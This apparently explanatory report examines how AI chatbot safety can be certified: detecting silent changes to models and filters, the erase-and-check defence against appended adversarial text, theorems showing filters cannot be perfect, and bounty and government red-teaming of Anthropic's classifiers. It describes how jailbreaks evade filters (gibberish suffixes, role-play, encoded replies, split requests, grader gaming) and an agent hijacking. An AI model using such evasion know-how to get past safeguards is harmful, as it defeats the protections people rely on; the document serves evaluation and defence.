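Two methods from 2026 are designed for repeated monitoring, which is harder than a single comparison because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, add up the evidence from successive measurements of 800 short requests each. In their trials, their method detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the next hourly measurement. It needed 18 measurements to detect a small change in temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

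*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer requests. It searches for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model then makes one of them clearly more likely. Five such prompts, with three replies each, are enough to check for a change. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a replacement the provider had announced. The method requires access to the first word the model produces, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

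### A filter that changes on Tuesday

Suppose a certifier tests the bookshop's chatbot on Monday with 200 jailbreaks that ask for the endings of novels. Four succeed, a rate of 2%, and the chatbot passes. On Tuesday the shop loosens its filter because customers complained that it blocks harmless questions about plots. The chatbot's weights, system prompt and name stay the same.

On Wednesday an outsider runs a model equality test with prompts that ask the chatbot to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. The filter never interferes with such prompts, before or after the change, so the test finds no difference, which is correct because the model is the same.

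The outsider then repeats Monday's 200 jailbreaks, and the chatbot gives away 20 endings, including the original four. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure for this situation, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = (requests with a different outcome) / (all requests) = 16/200 = 8%.

Even if nothing had changed, some outcomes would differ between any two runs, but each difference would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all 16 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)^16, or about 1 in 33,000. The outsider can therefore be confident that the chatbot has become easier to jailbreak, but not that the filter is the reason.

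The outsider could miss a subtler change. If the new filter let through an extra 1% of jailbreaks, the outsider would expect two new failures in 200, which could easily be luck. If it let through only questions in Morse code and Monday's list had none, D would not change. D would also stay the same if the chatbot answered the same requests as before but in more harmful detail.

If the test is repeated every day, the bookshop might suspend the account for sending jailbreaks, as Baidu did with Ernie users. The terms of service may also prohibit the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine AI companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way.

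The filter is only one of the parts that a provider can change.

| Change | What an outsider could notice | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different wording on almost any prompt | Too few samples for a small change |
| System prompt | A new tone, format or pattern of refusals | An instruction about a topic that no test prompt raises |
| Filter | Different outcomes for requests near its threshold | Test prompts that are all harmless |
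| Routing between models | A mixture of two kinds of reply | A small share of rerouted requests, or rerouting only for some topics or accounts |
| Reasoning level (how much the model works through before it answers) | Quicker or worse answers to hard questions | Hidden reasoning and easy test prompts |

Real incidents suggest that routing is hard to notice. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and went undetected for weeks. Even an outsider who detects a mixture of models may be unable to tell what is in it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that if two substitute models look alike on the test, an auditor can determine only their combined share from the replies. Lowering the reasoning level does not change the weights, so a test of model identity can miss it. *Did You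 Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for this change.

These tests can also be too sensitive. Leshin and colleagues detected a change at one hosting company, which turned out to have switched hardware after a machine failed. Such an alarm is a reason to repeat the jailbreak test, but it does not show that the chatbot has become less safe, just as the lack of an alarm on Wednesday did not show that it was still safe.

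### What a certificate must name

The name "ChatGPT" is too vague for a certificate, and so is any model name that the provider can reassign to a new version. DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Developers can usually avoid this by version pinning, which means requesting a dated or otherwise fixed version. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names in their APIs. But none of the seven that also ran a chatbot app disclosed which dated version the app used, so a certificate for a pinned version wouldn't tell an ordinary user much.

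Even in the API, pinning a model version may not hold everything constant. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each reply. The steadiest name, a pinned version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and another pinned version returned 163. They conclude that a dated name does not lead to one consistent configuration. The data support this, but OpenAI has not said exactly what the code covers, and many of the differences may come from servers and software that have no effect on safety.

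A certificate therefore has to specify a configuration as well as a version. The bookshop's certificate would list the dated model, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules, the reasoning level, and the type of account and app. It also needs the test date, so that a later investigator can look up what the service was running then.

The hardest part is deciding which changes void the certificate. If every change did, a failed machine could end a certificate overnight, but if only new weights did, the bookshop's certificate would still have been valid after Tuesday. Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in ability or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, updated documentation after a measurable drift in ordinary behaviour, and disclosure within a set time after a change to a component such as a filter or system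 prompt. For a jailbreak certificate, disclosing a filter change is not enough, because the filter may be what made the chatbot pass. The certifier should at least rerun the jailbreak test. Providers should probably be allowed to make urgent repairs before the retest, or they would risk their certificates by fixing a newly published jailbreak.

Somebody also has to check that the named configuration is the one in use. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation. One technical solution is attestation, in which a protected part of the processor signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and lost less than 3% of its throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, although a single request lost about 15%. Ristea and Mavroudis point out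 that the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale doesn't exist yet and that the provider has to take part. The signed statement would also have to cover the filters and the system prompt, or changes to them would go undetected. Until such attestation is available, a certifier depends on the provider to report changes, or on continuous auditing with access to the provider's records.

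## Erase-and-check: a mathematical guarantee against added text

Unlike a test, a robustness certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, as long as they belong to a defined set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the earliest certificates for harmful requests to language models. Its set consists of harmful requests with extra text added.

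Erase-and-check was a response to a program that other researchers had just published, which searched for near-gibberish strings to append to forbidden requests. With strings only 20 tokens long, the program succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5. Defences that looked for gibberish helped until newer programs began to write natural-looking strings.

### The method and its proof

Erase-and-check uses a filter that labels a text harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the user's whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check blocks the message.

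Suppose the bookshop's chatbot uses d = 4 and each word is one token. A customer writes "Tell me how the novel ends tulip ladder seven". The last three words might confuse the filter, but erase-and-check also runs the filter on the version without them, "Tell me how the novel ends", which it recognises.

To prove the guarantee in general, let P be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let α be any added text of at most d tokens.

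1. Erase-and-check runs the filter on P + α with the last 0, 1, …, d tokens erased.
2. Since α has at most d tokens, one of these versions is P.
3. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check blocks P + α.

The proof doesn't depend on what α contains or how the attacker found it, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the filter's weights. To calculate the certified detection rate, a tester only has to run the filter on a list of harmful requests without added text, and doesn't have to carry out any attacks. If the filter flags 92% of the requests, erase-and-check blocks at least 92% of them after any attack in the set. If the filter's answers vary from run to run, the same argument applies to the probability that it flags each request.

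One flagged version is enough because attackers want to make harmful requests look harmless and gain little from doing the reverse. Certificates for image classifiers usually have to protect against errors in both directions, and many use randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the erased versions could certify added text of at most d/2 tokens, and less if the filter flagged only a few of the versions.

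### The price of a larger attack set

An attacker can add text in places other than the end of the message. Kumar and colleagues defined three attack modes, each including those above it in the table. Here n is the length of the message the chatbot receives, including any added text.

| Attack mode | Position of the added tokens | Versions to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | d + 1 | 21 for d = 20 |
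| Insertion | In one block anywhere | Up to n × d + 1 | 411 for n = 30 and d = 20 |
| Infusion | Scattered anywhere | Every way to erase up to d of the n tokens | 4,526 for n = 30 and d = 3 |

The proof is the same for all three, because one of the erased versions always equals the original request. The number of versions to check differs greatly, though. For infusion with d = 3 and a 30-token message, there is one version with nothing erased, 30 with one token erased, 435 with two and 4,060 with three, or 4,526 in total. Raising d to 6 increases the total to 768,212.

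More checks also mean more chances to block a harmless message by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged each harmless version with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless messages and 4,526 checks would block about 99%. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. Real filters block far fewer harmless messages than this, because the versions of one message resemble each other and the filter tends to get them all right or all wrong.

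Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. A customer might ask the bookshop, "Tell me how the novel ends up on school reading lists". Without its last five words, this is the forbidden request, so erase-and-check blocks it whenever d is at least 5. The guarantee requires this because it covers every continuation of a flagged request by up to d tokens, including those that make the request harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a dangerous request followed by an instruction not to answer it, and concludes that the certified suffix length should not be too large.

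### Results with two filters

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with two filters. One was Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to treat unclear or incomplete requests as not harmful. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they trained on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, plus erased versions of the harmless ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 blunt requests, such as one for a bomb-making tutorial. ChatGPT wrote the harmless requests.

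Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 that the researchers had kept out of its training. These are also the certified detection rates for all three modes and any d. In suffix mode with d = 20, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless requests and the DistilBERT version 98%.

When the researchers attacked the DistilBERT filter on its own with an automated search, 20 added tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check around the filter, the proof guarantees that all 120 of those requests are detected, whatever suffix of that length is added.

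The table shows how DistilBERT did on 120 harmless requests in the more general modes, on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

| Mode | Most tokens erased (d) | Harmless requests let through | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
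| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower in insertion mode, and its accuracy on harmless requests fell faster as d grew. The researchers stopped at 12 erased tokens for insertion and 3 for infusion. They also tried shortcuts, one of which checked only a random 30% of the suffix versions. It still caught more than 90% of the automated attacks and took less than 0.03 seconds, but a method that skips versions has no certificate.

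The times for insertion mode barely change after d = 10 because the test requests averaged only about 14 tokens, and none had more than 33, so there was often nothing left to erase. People send hosted chatbots much longer messages. For a message of 1,000 tokens, insertion mode with d = 20 would need almost 20,000 checks, while suffix mode would still need only 21.

The detection and false-alarm rates probably overstate the method's performance too. DistilBERT's training and test requests came from the same collection, and even for requests of that kind, 120 successes out of 120 are compatible with a miss rate of about 2.5%. The harmless requests were about subjects such as Halloween, Marie Curie, and supply and demand, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would block a chemistry student or a security engineer, whose questions look more like forbidden ones. The certified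 detection rate doesn't measure these false alarms, because it counts only harmful requests.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The proof requires the original request to appear word for word in the message. If the customer rephrases it or writes it in Morse code, erasing tokens doesn't bring the original back, and detection depends on whether the filter recognises the new form. In a long conversation, the forbidden request may never appear in one piece. Insertion mode would cover a short role-play introduction followed by the unchanged request, but role-play jailbreaks are often hundreds of tokens long and make the request part of the story.

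*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that examine the user's input, tested erase-and-check on persona attacks, a form of role-play. Erasing as much as half the message, 198 tokens on average, made no difference to the result. None of the erased versions matched a plain harmful request, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that a common class of jailbreak lies outside the certified set, and that increasing d would not change this.

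The certificate also does not cover any request that the filter misses in its original form. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of a list of very direct requests. An attacker could send one of those without adding any text.

An outsider can't confirm that a provider uses erase-and-check, because an ordinary filter or the model's own refusals could also block every message with added text. An apparent failure is also hard to interpret. If a chatbot declines a request but answers it with ten words added, the provider could explain that the model had declined the plain request and the filter had never flagged it, so the guarantee didn't apply. Anthropic's API would help, since it marks a classifier's refusal separately from the model's, but it wouldn't reveal d or the attack mode. A certifier would need to see the filter, its settings, and evidence that the procedure runs on every message.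 The certifier would also have to repeat the clean test whenever the filter changed.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to certify defences against other kinds of attack, often with guarantees that are weaker or harder to interpret.

One line of work builds on SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a message and combines the model's replies. Its original proof assumes that an attack stops working once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two types of attack and found that their success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. This is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, and a new attack might tolerate changed characters better.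 *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general. Its own defence needs only black-box access, so it works with closed-source models.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed for a certificate against changed tokens, which would cover some light rewording. Their method hides a random selection of the message's tokens and asks the model to judge the rest. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. An attacker's changes don't affect the votes in which they are hidden. The paper reports certificates for many changed tokens, but the condition in its theorem differs from the one in its proof. According to the proof, the leading verdict's probability must exceed the other's by more than 2 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that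 all the changed tokens are hidden. The recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens visible, so for a single change ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so under the proof's condition the recommended setting can't certify a message against even one changed token.

Guarantees also weaken as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is certified to be safe with a probability of 99%, the simplest bound for 20 turns is 0.99^20, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter bound by grouping similar states of a conversation, and six models did better in experiments than their bounds required. But it defines those states in embedding space, where lists of numbers represent the text. A buyer can understand "up to 20 added tokens", but would find it hard to tell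 which conversations lie within a given distance in that space.

Formal verification can also show that a filter fails. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes regions meant to represent harmful content and calculates whether a classifier flags everything inside them. The researchers trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For every version of the box-shaped regions they tried, all three classifiers failed to flag some points, though these points may not correspond to sentences anyone could type.

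Other certificates are statistical. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the risk of harmful output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces a harmful answer to a given prompt. Ordinary sampling isn't very informative when harmful answers are rare. If 1,000 replies are all harmless, the 99% confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.5%. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers to find a lower bound above zero, which could prove that a model is at least somewhat unsafe. Bounds like these are useful for estimating risk in a specified setting, but they don't protect against an attacker who looks for a prompt outside it.

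### Whether any filter could be perfect

Each of these certificates leaves out some attacks, and some theoretical work suggests that this is unavoidable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that no filter can reliably stop all forbidden content.

Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and do something harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter that could always classify such programs could also tell whether any calculation ever ends, which Turing proved impossible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They point to decades of trouble with virus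 detection as a sign that the practical problem is also hard.

Their argument about encoded replies holds for replies of limited length. Suppose a customer and the bookshop's chatbot have agreed that "Have a lovely afternoon" stands for "The gardener did it". A filter that checks only the reply can't detect this. If the user may know any code and the model can apply it correctly, every reply could be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. The proof depends on the filter having no access to the user's instructions, so this strict result doesn't apply to a filter that checks both sides of the conversation, as Glukhov and colleagues note. Attackers also rarely know which replies a filter permits, so they would have to use a general method such as encryption. A provider could block replies its filter can't read, but this would also block some harmless ones.

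The remaining argument is that a user could ask for the harmless parts of a forbidden answer in separate conversations, and a filter that sees one conversation at a time would allow each part. This works only if the user knows how to divide the request and put the answers together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a sequel, proposes limiting how much forbidden information an attacker can expect to gain over k interactions, instead of judging whether each answer is allowed. It would enforce the limit by adding randomness to the answers.

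Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, where perfect detection is rarely possible. They recommend measures such as monitoring users and restricting what untrusted users and inputs can access. Suspending accounts is a defence of this kind.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show a limit that doesn't require unlimited memory. Filters usually have to be much faster and cheaper than the models they protect. The proof exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The standard puzzle asks for the value of

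r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. To find it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

The theorem concerns a forbidden request that is locked in a time-lock puzzle and hidden in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that would recover and carry out the hidden request, but no filter that runs much faster than the model could distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

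The theorem shows that no fast external filter works for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents it more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system. The proof uses a model built for the purpose, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues themselves call contrived, so it doesn't show that a given company's filter must fail on that company's model. In the version for the ICLR conference, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they defend this example by arguing that an outside body without access to a model's internals would need a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They conclude that auditors should have access to the internals, such as the weights. This is a good argument against relying on filters that outsiders impose, but it has less force against a provider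 that designs a filter for a model it can inspect.

Providers can also avoid the theorem's assumptions. They can give the filter about as much computing power as the model, although this is expensive. They can monitor the model's internal activations, as OpenAI does for higher-risk uses, which makes the safeguard internal. They can also check the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about such output filters, which holds even for filters more powerful than the model, but it concerns harm that is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a subtly harmful effect. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harmful replies are easy to identify.

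More computing power may not be enough in practice. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that the rate of harmful output fell as they used more computing power for filtering, but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tried. A different filter might still do better.

*No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when a filter can block every forbidden text and no permitted ones. If a model can produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that behave harmfully. Without one, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Real chatbots have a maximum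 reply length, so they have only finitely many possible replies and a perfect filter exists in principle, but the proof doesn't provide a practical way to build it.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely err in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted replies as one likes. They also warn that a low average error doesn't limit the damage from attackers. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time, attackers will succeed five times per million uses, however well the filter handles everyone else.

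Amer and colleagues suggest controlling the actions of systems that can act, such as chatbots that send emails or run code. If a monitor sees every action before it happens and can block it, it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, even when no filter could have predicted them from the text. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with weapon instructions. For such cases, they recommend that a requirement state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to, and the adversary it assumes. Erase-and-check defines its adversary exactly, as anyone who adds up to d tokens to an unchanged request, but a buyer would still need to know how many real attackers stay within that limit.

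## Anthropic's classifiers, tested by bounty hunters and government institutes

Erase-and-check proves that added text can't hide a request the filter already recognises, but it doesn't help when the request comes in new words, in code or inside a story. To handle those cases, Anthropic trained filters on as many disguised requests as it could generate, then paid people to get past them. This produces a record of how long people tried and what they found, but no proof.

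### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content the filters should block or allow. The paper's example for chemical weapons allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. The bookshop's constitution might allow questions about plots, authors and clues, and forbid anything that identifies the murderer. Without the list of allowed content, the filters block too many harmless questions.

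A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic trains the filters on all of this, together with harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

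The input filter reads the user's message before the model answers. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, such as one in which "Have a lovely afternoon" means "The gardener did it". As the model writes its reply, the output filter estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The service cuts the reply off once the estimate crosses a threshold.

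The service can't take back a decision to stop, so in practice the highest estimate so far decides what happens to a reply. Ideally the filter would train on that highest estimate. But then only one token in each example would supply a correction, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore blended two quantities:

training estimate = (1 − ω) × estimate at this token + ω × highest estimate so far

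They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the filter began with the stable version and ended with the realistic one.

### Ten questions and a $15,000 reward

Anthropic ran the first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws). It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants received a description of the defence and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its jailbreak got answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. From usage logs and participants' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the group spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

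Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They worry about an attacker who has no expertise, needs help with many steps, and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In the bounty, a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten questions. A language model graded each answer against key points from the answers of a model without safety training, and an answer counted if it earned at least half that model's average score.

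None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

The claim that no one found a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how many questions a jailbreak must answer and in how much detail. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic required success on all ten questions, since a jailbreak that worked on some of them would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's researchers later described a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. By that definition, and if answers needed only half the detail, at least nine reports would have qualified.

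Sharma and colleagues have two replies to this kind of objection. First, they say the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants softened a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that picked up points through length, so many high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. Second, they offer a simple model of a weapons project as a chain of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who lacks four answers might find two of them in a library and try a different jailbreak for the others.

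One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed on all ten questions because a programming error in the service around the output filter let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the response. The filter itself had worked, so a certifier who tested only the filter would have missed the problem.

The more serious limitation is that this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. It is also hard to know how much of its resistance to jailbreaks came from telling harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from blocking nearly everything scientific.

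### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built filters that needed less computing power, with better-tuned thresholds and many more examples of allowed content, this time for chemical weapons only. In tests with thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

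The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded every jailbreak that failed on a model without safety training. They also replayed a sample of messages from the bounty, to which a safety-trained Claude without filters gave a harmful answer only about 14% of the time. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%. The model versions and grading rules differed somewhat between the two tests, but most of the gap between 14% and 86% probably comes from the choice of attacks.

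The attacks in both comparisons were static. People had spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks to the version that refused 44% of traffic, but nobody in the bounty had attacked the version that refused an extra 0.38%. A certificate would have to report resistance and over-refusal for the same version.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

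For five days nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants passed them all in the last two days, one with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second participant's method borderline, because the participant had to feed the chatbot parts of the last answer and change the method substantially for some other questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

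The challenge's result depended on how long it ran and how much help participants got. If it had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have announced a perfect result for the same filters. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the filters. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

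### Constitutional Classifiers++

Filters that judge the message and the reply separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Further tests at Anthropic confirmed this weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the message first and then evaluates the reply in light of the message.

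Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much evading the older filters reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Under two of the successful kinds of attack, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%, on a test where guessing scores 25%. So an answer that gets past the filters may be much worse than the model's best. The drop varied a lot, though, and they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

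The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the old pair. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the first classifier can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

In the final design the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the activations that the chatbot's model produces anyway:

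probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at a given token, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word would not get a whole reply flagged. For a mid-sized open model, they estimated that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier checks it, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a certificate for this design could not carry over to new weights.

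Cunningham and colleagues ran bounty tests on all four designs, using eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions in half as much detail as an unrestricted model would.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
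| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, an intermediate step. Compared with the old pair, the final design uses about 29 times less compute, which is still a very large saving. The improvement in over-refusal is smaller than the paper suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the old pair's rate in the new study was only 0.073%.

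The evidence that the final design resists jailbreaks better than the old pair is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computing power. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the old pair's rate. But if the two designs were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final design, which received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts. The chance that at most one did would then be about 15%, so luck could explain the difference. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed over time. The final design is probably at least as strong as the old one, but these counts don't establish that it is four times as strong.

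No bounty hunter got all eight questions answered on either of the two staged designs. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What a count of hours can establish

The first bounty is good evidence that people like its participants would need more than about 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, by the bounty's strict definition. If such people find one at random every M hours on average, the chance that they find none in H hours is e^(−H/M). The participants spent about 4,720 hours and found none, which would have a probability below 5% if M were less than about 1,600. With the lowest estimate of the hours spent, that limit drops to about 1,100.

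This describes how much work it takes to find a flaw, but not how many flaws the system has. A system with one flaw that takes 2,000 hours to find has the same M as a system with 100 flaws that each take 200,000 hours, and the two would look identical in a bounty. After somebody finds a flaw and the provider repairs it, the first system has none left, while the second still has 99.

M is also an average over many attackers, and one with the right idea may need far less. Bounty hunters spent about 1,736 hours on the final design of Constitutional Classifiers++, but the one who found the high-risk vulnerability needed only 30. On the old pair of filters, four people found jailbreaks that worked on every question, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours each. Once an attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the provider reacts.

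### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government institutes

Bounty hunters had a description of the defence and a chat window. Two government bodies got much more access in 2025: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse between May and August 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance, and access to the models that monitor safety inside the company. Anthropic gave both CAISI and AISI access to its classifiers and, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), to its systems at various stages of development.

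Unlike Deng and colleagues, who lacked this access to Bard, testers can grade a jailbreak against the answers of a model without guardrails. They can also check each filter separately for weaknesses that another filter would hide.

Government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. CyberScoop also reports that CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. This was hijacking rather than jailbreaking, but it shows why a provider's own assessment of a flaw needs checking.

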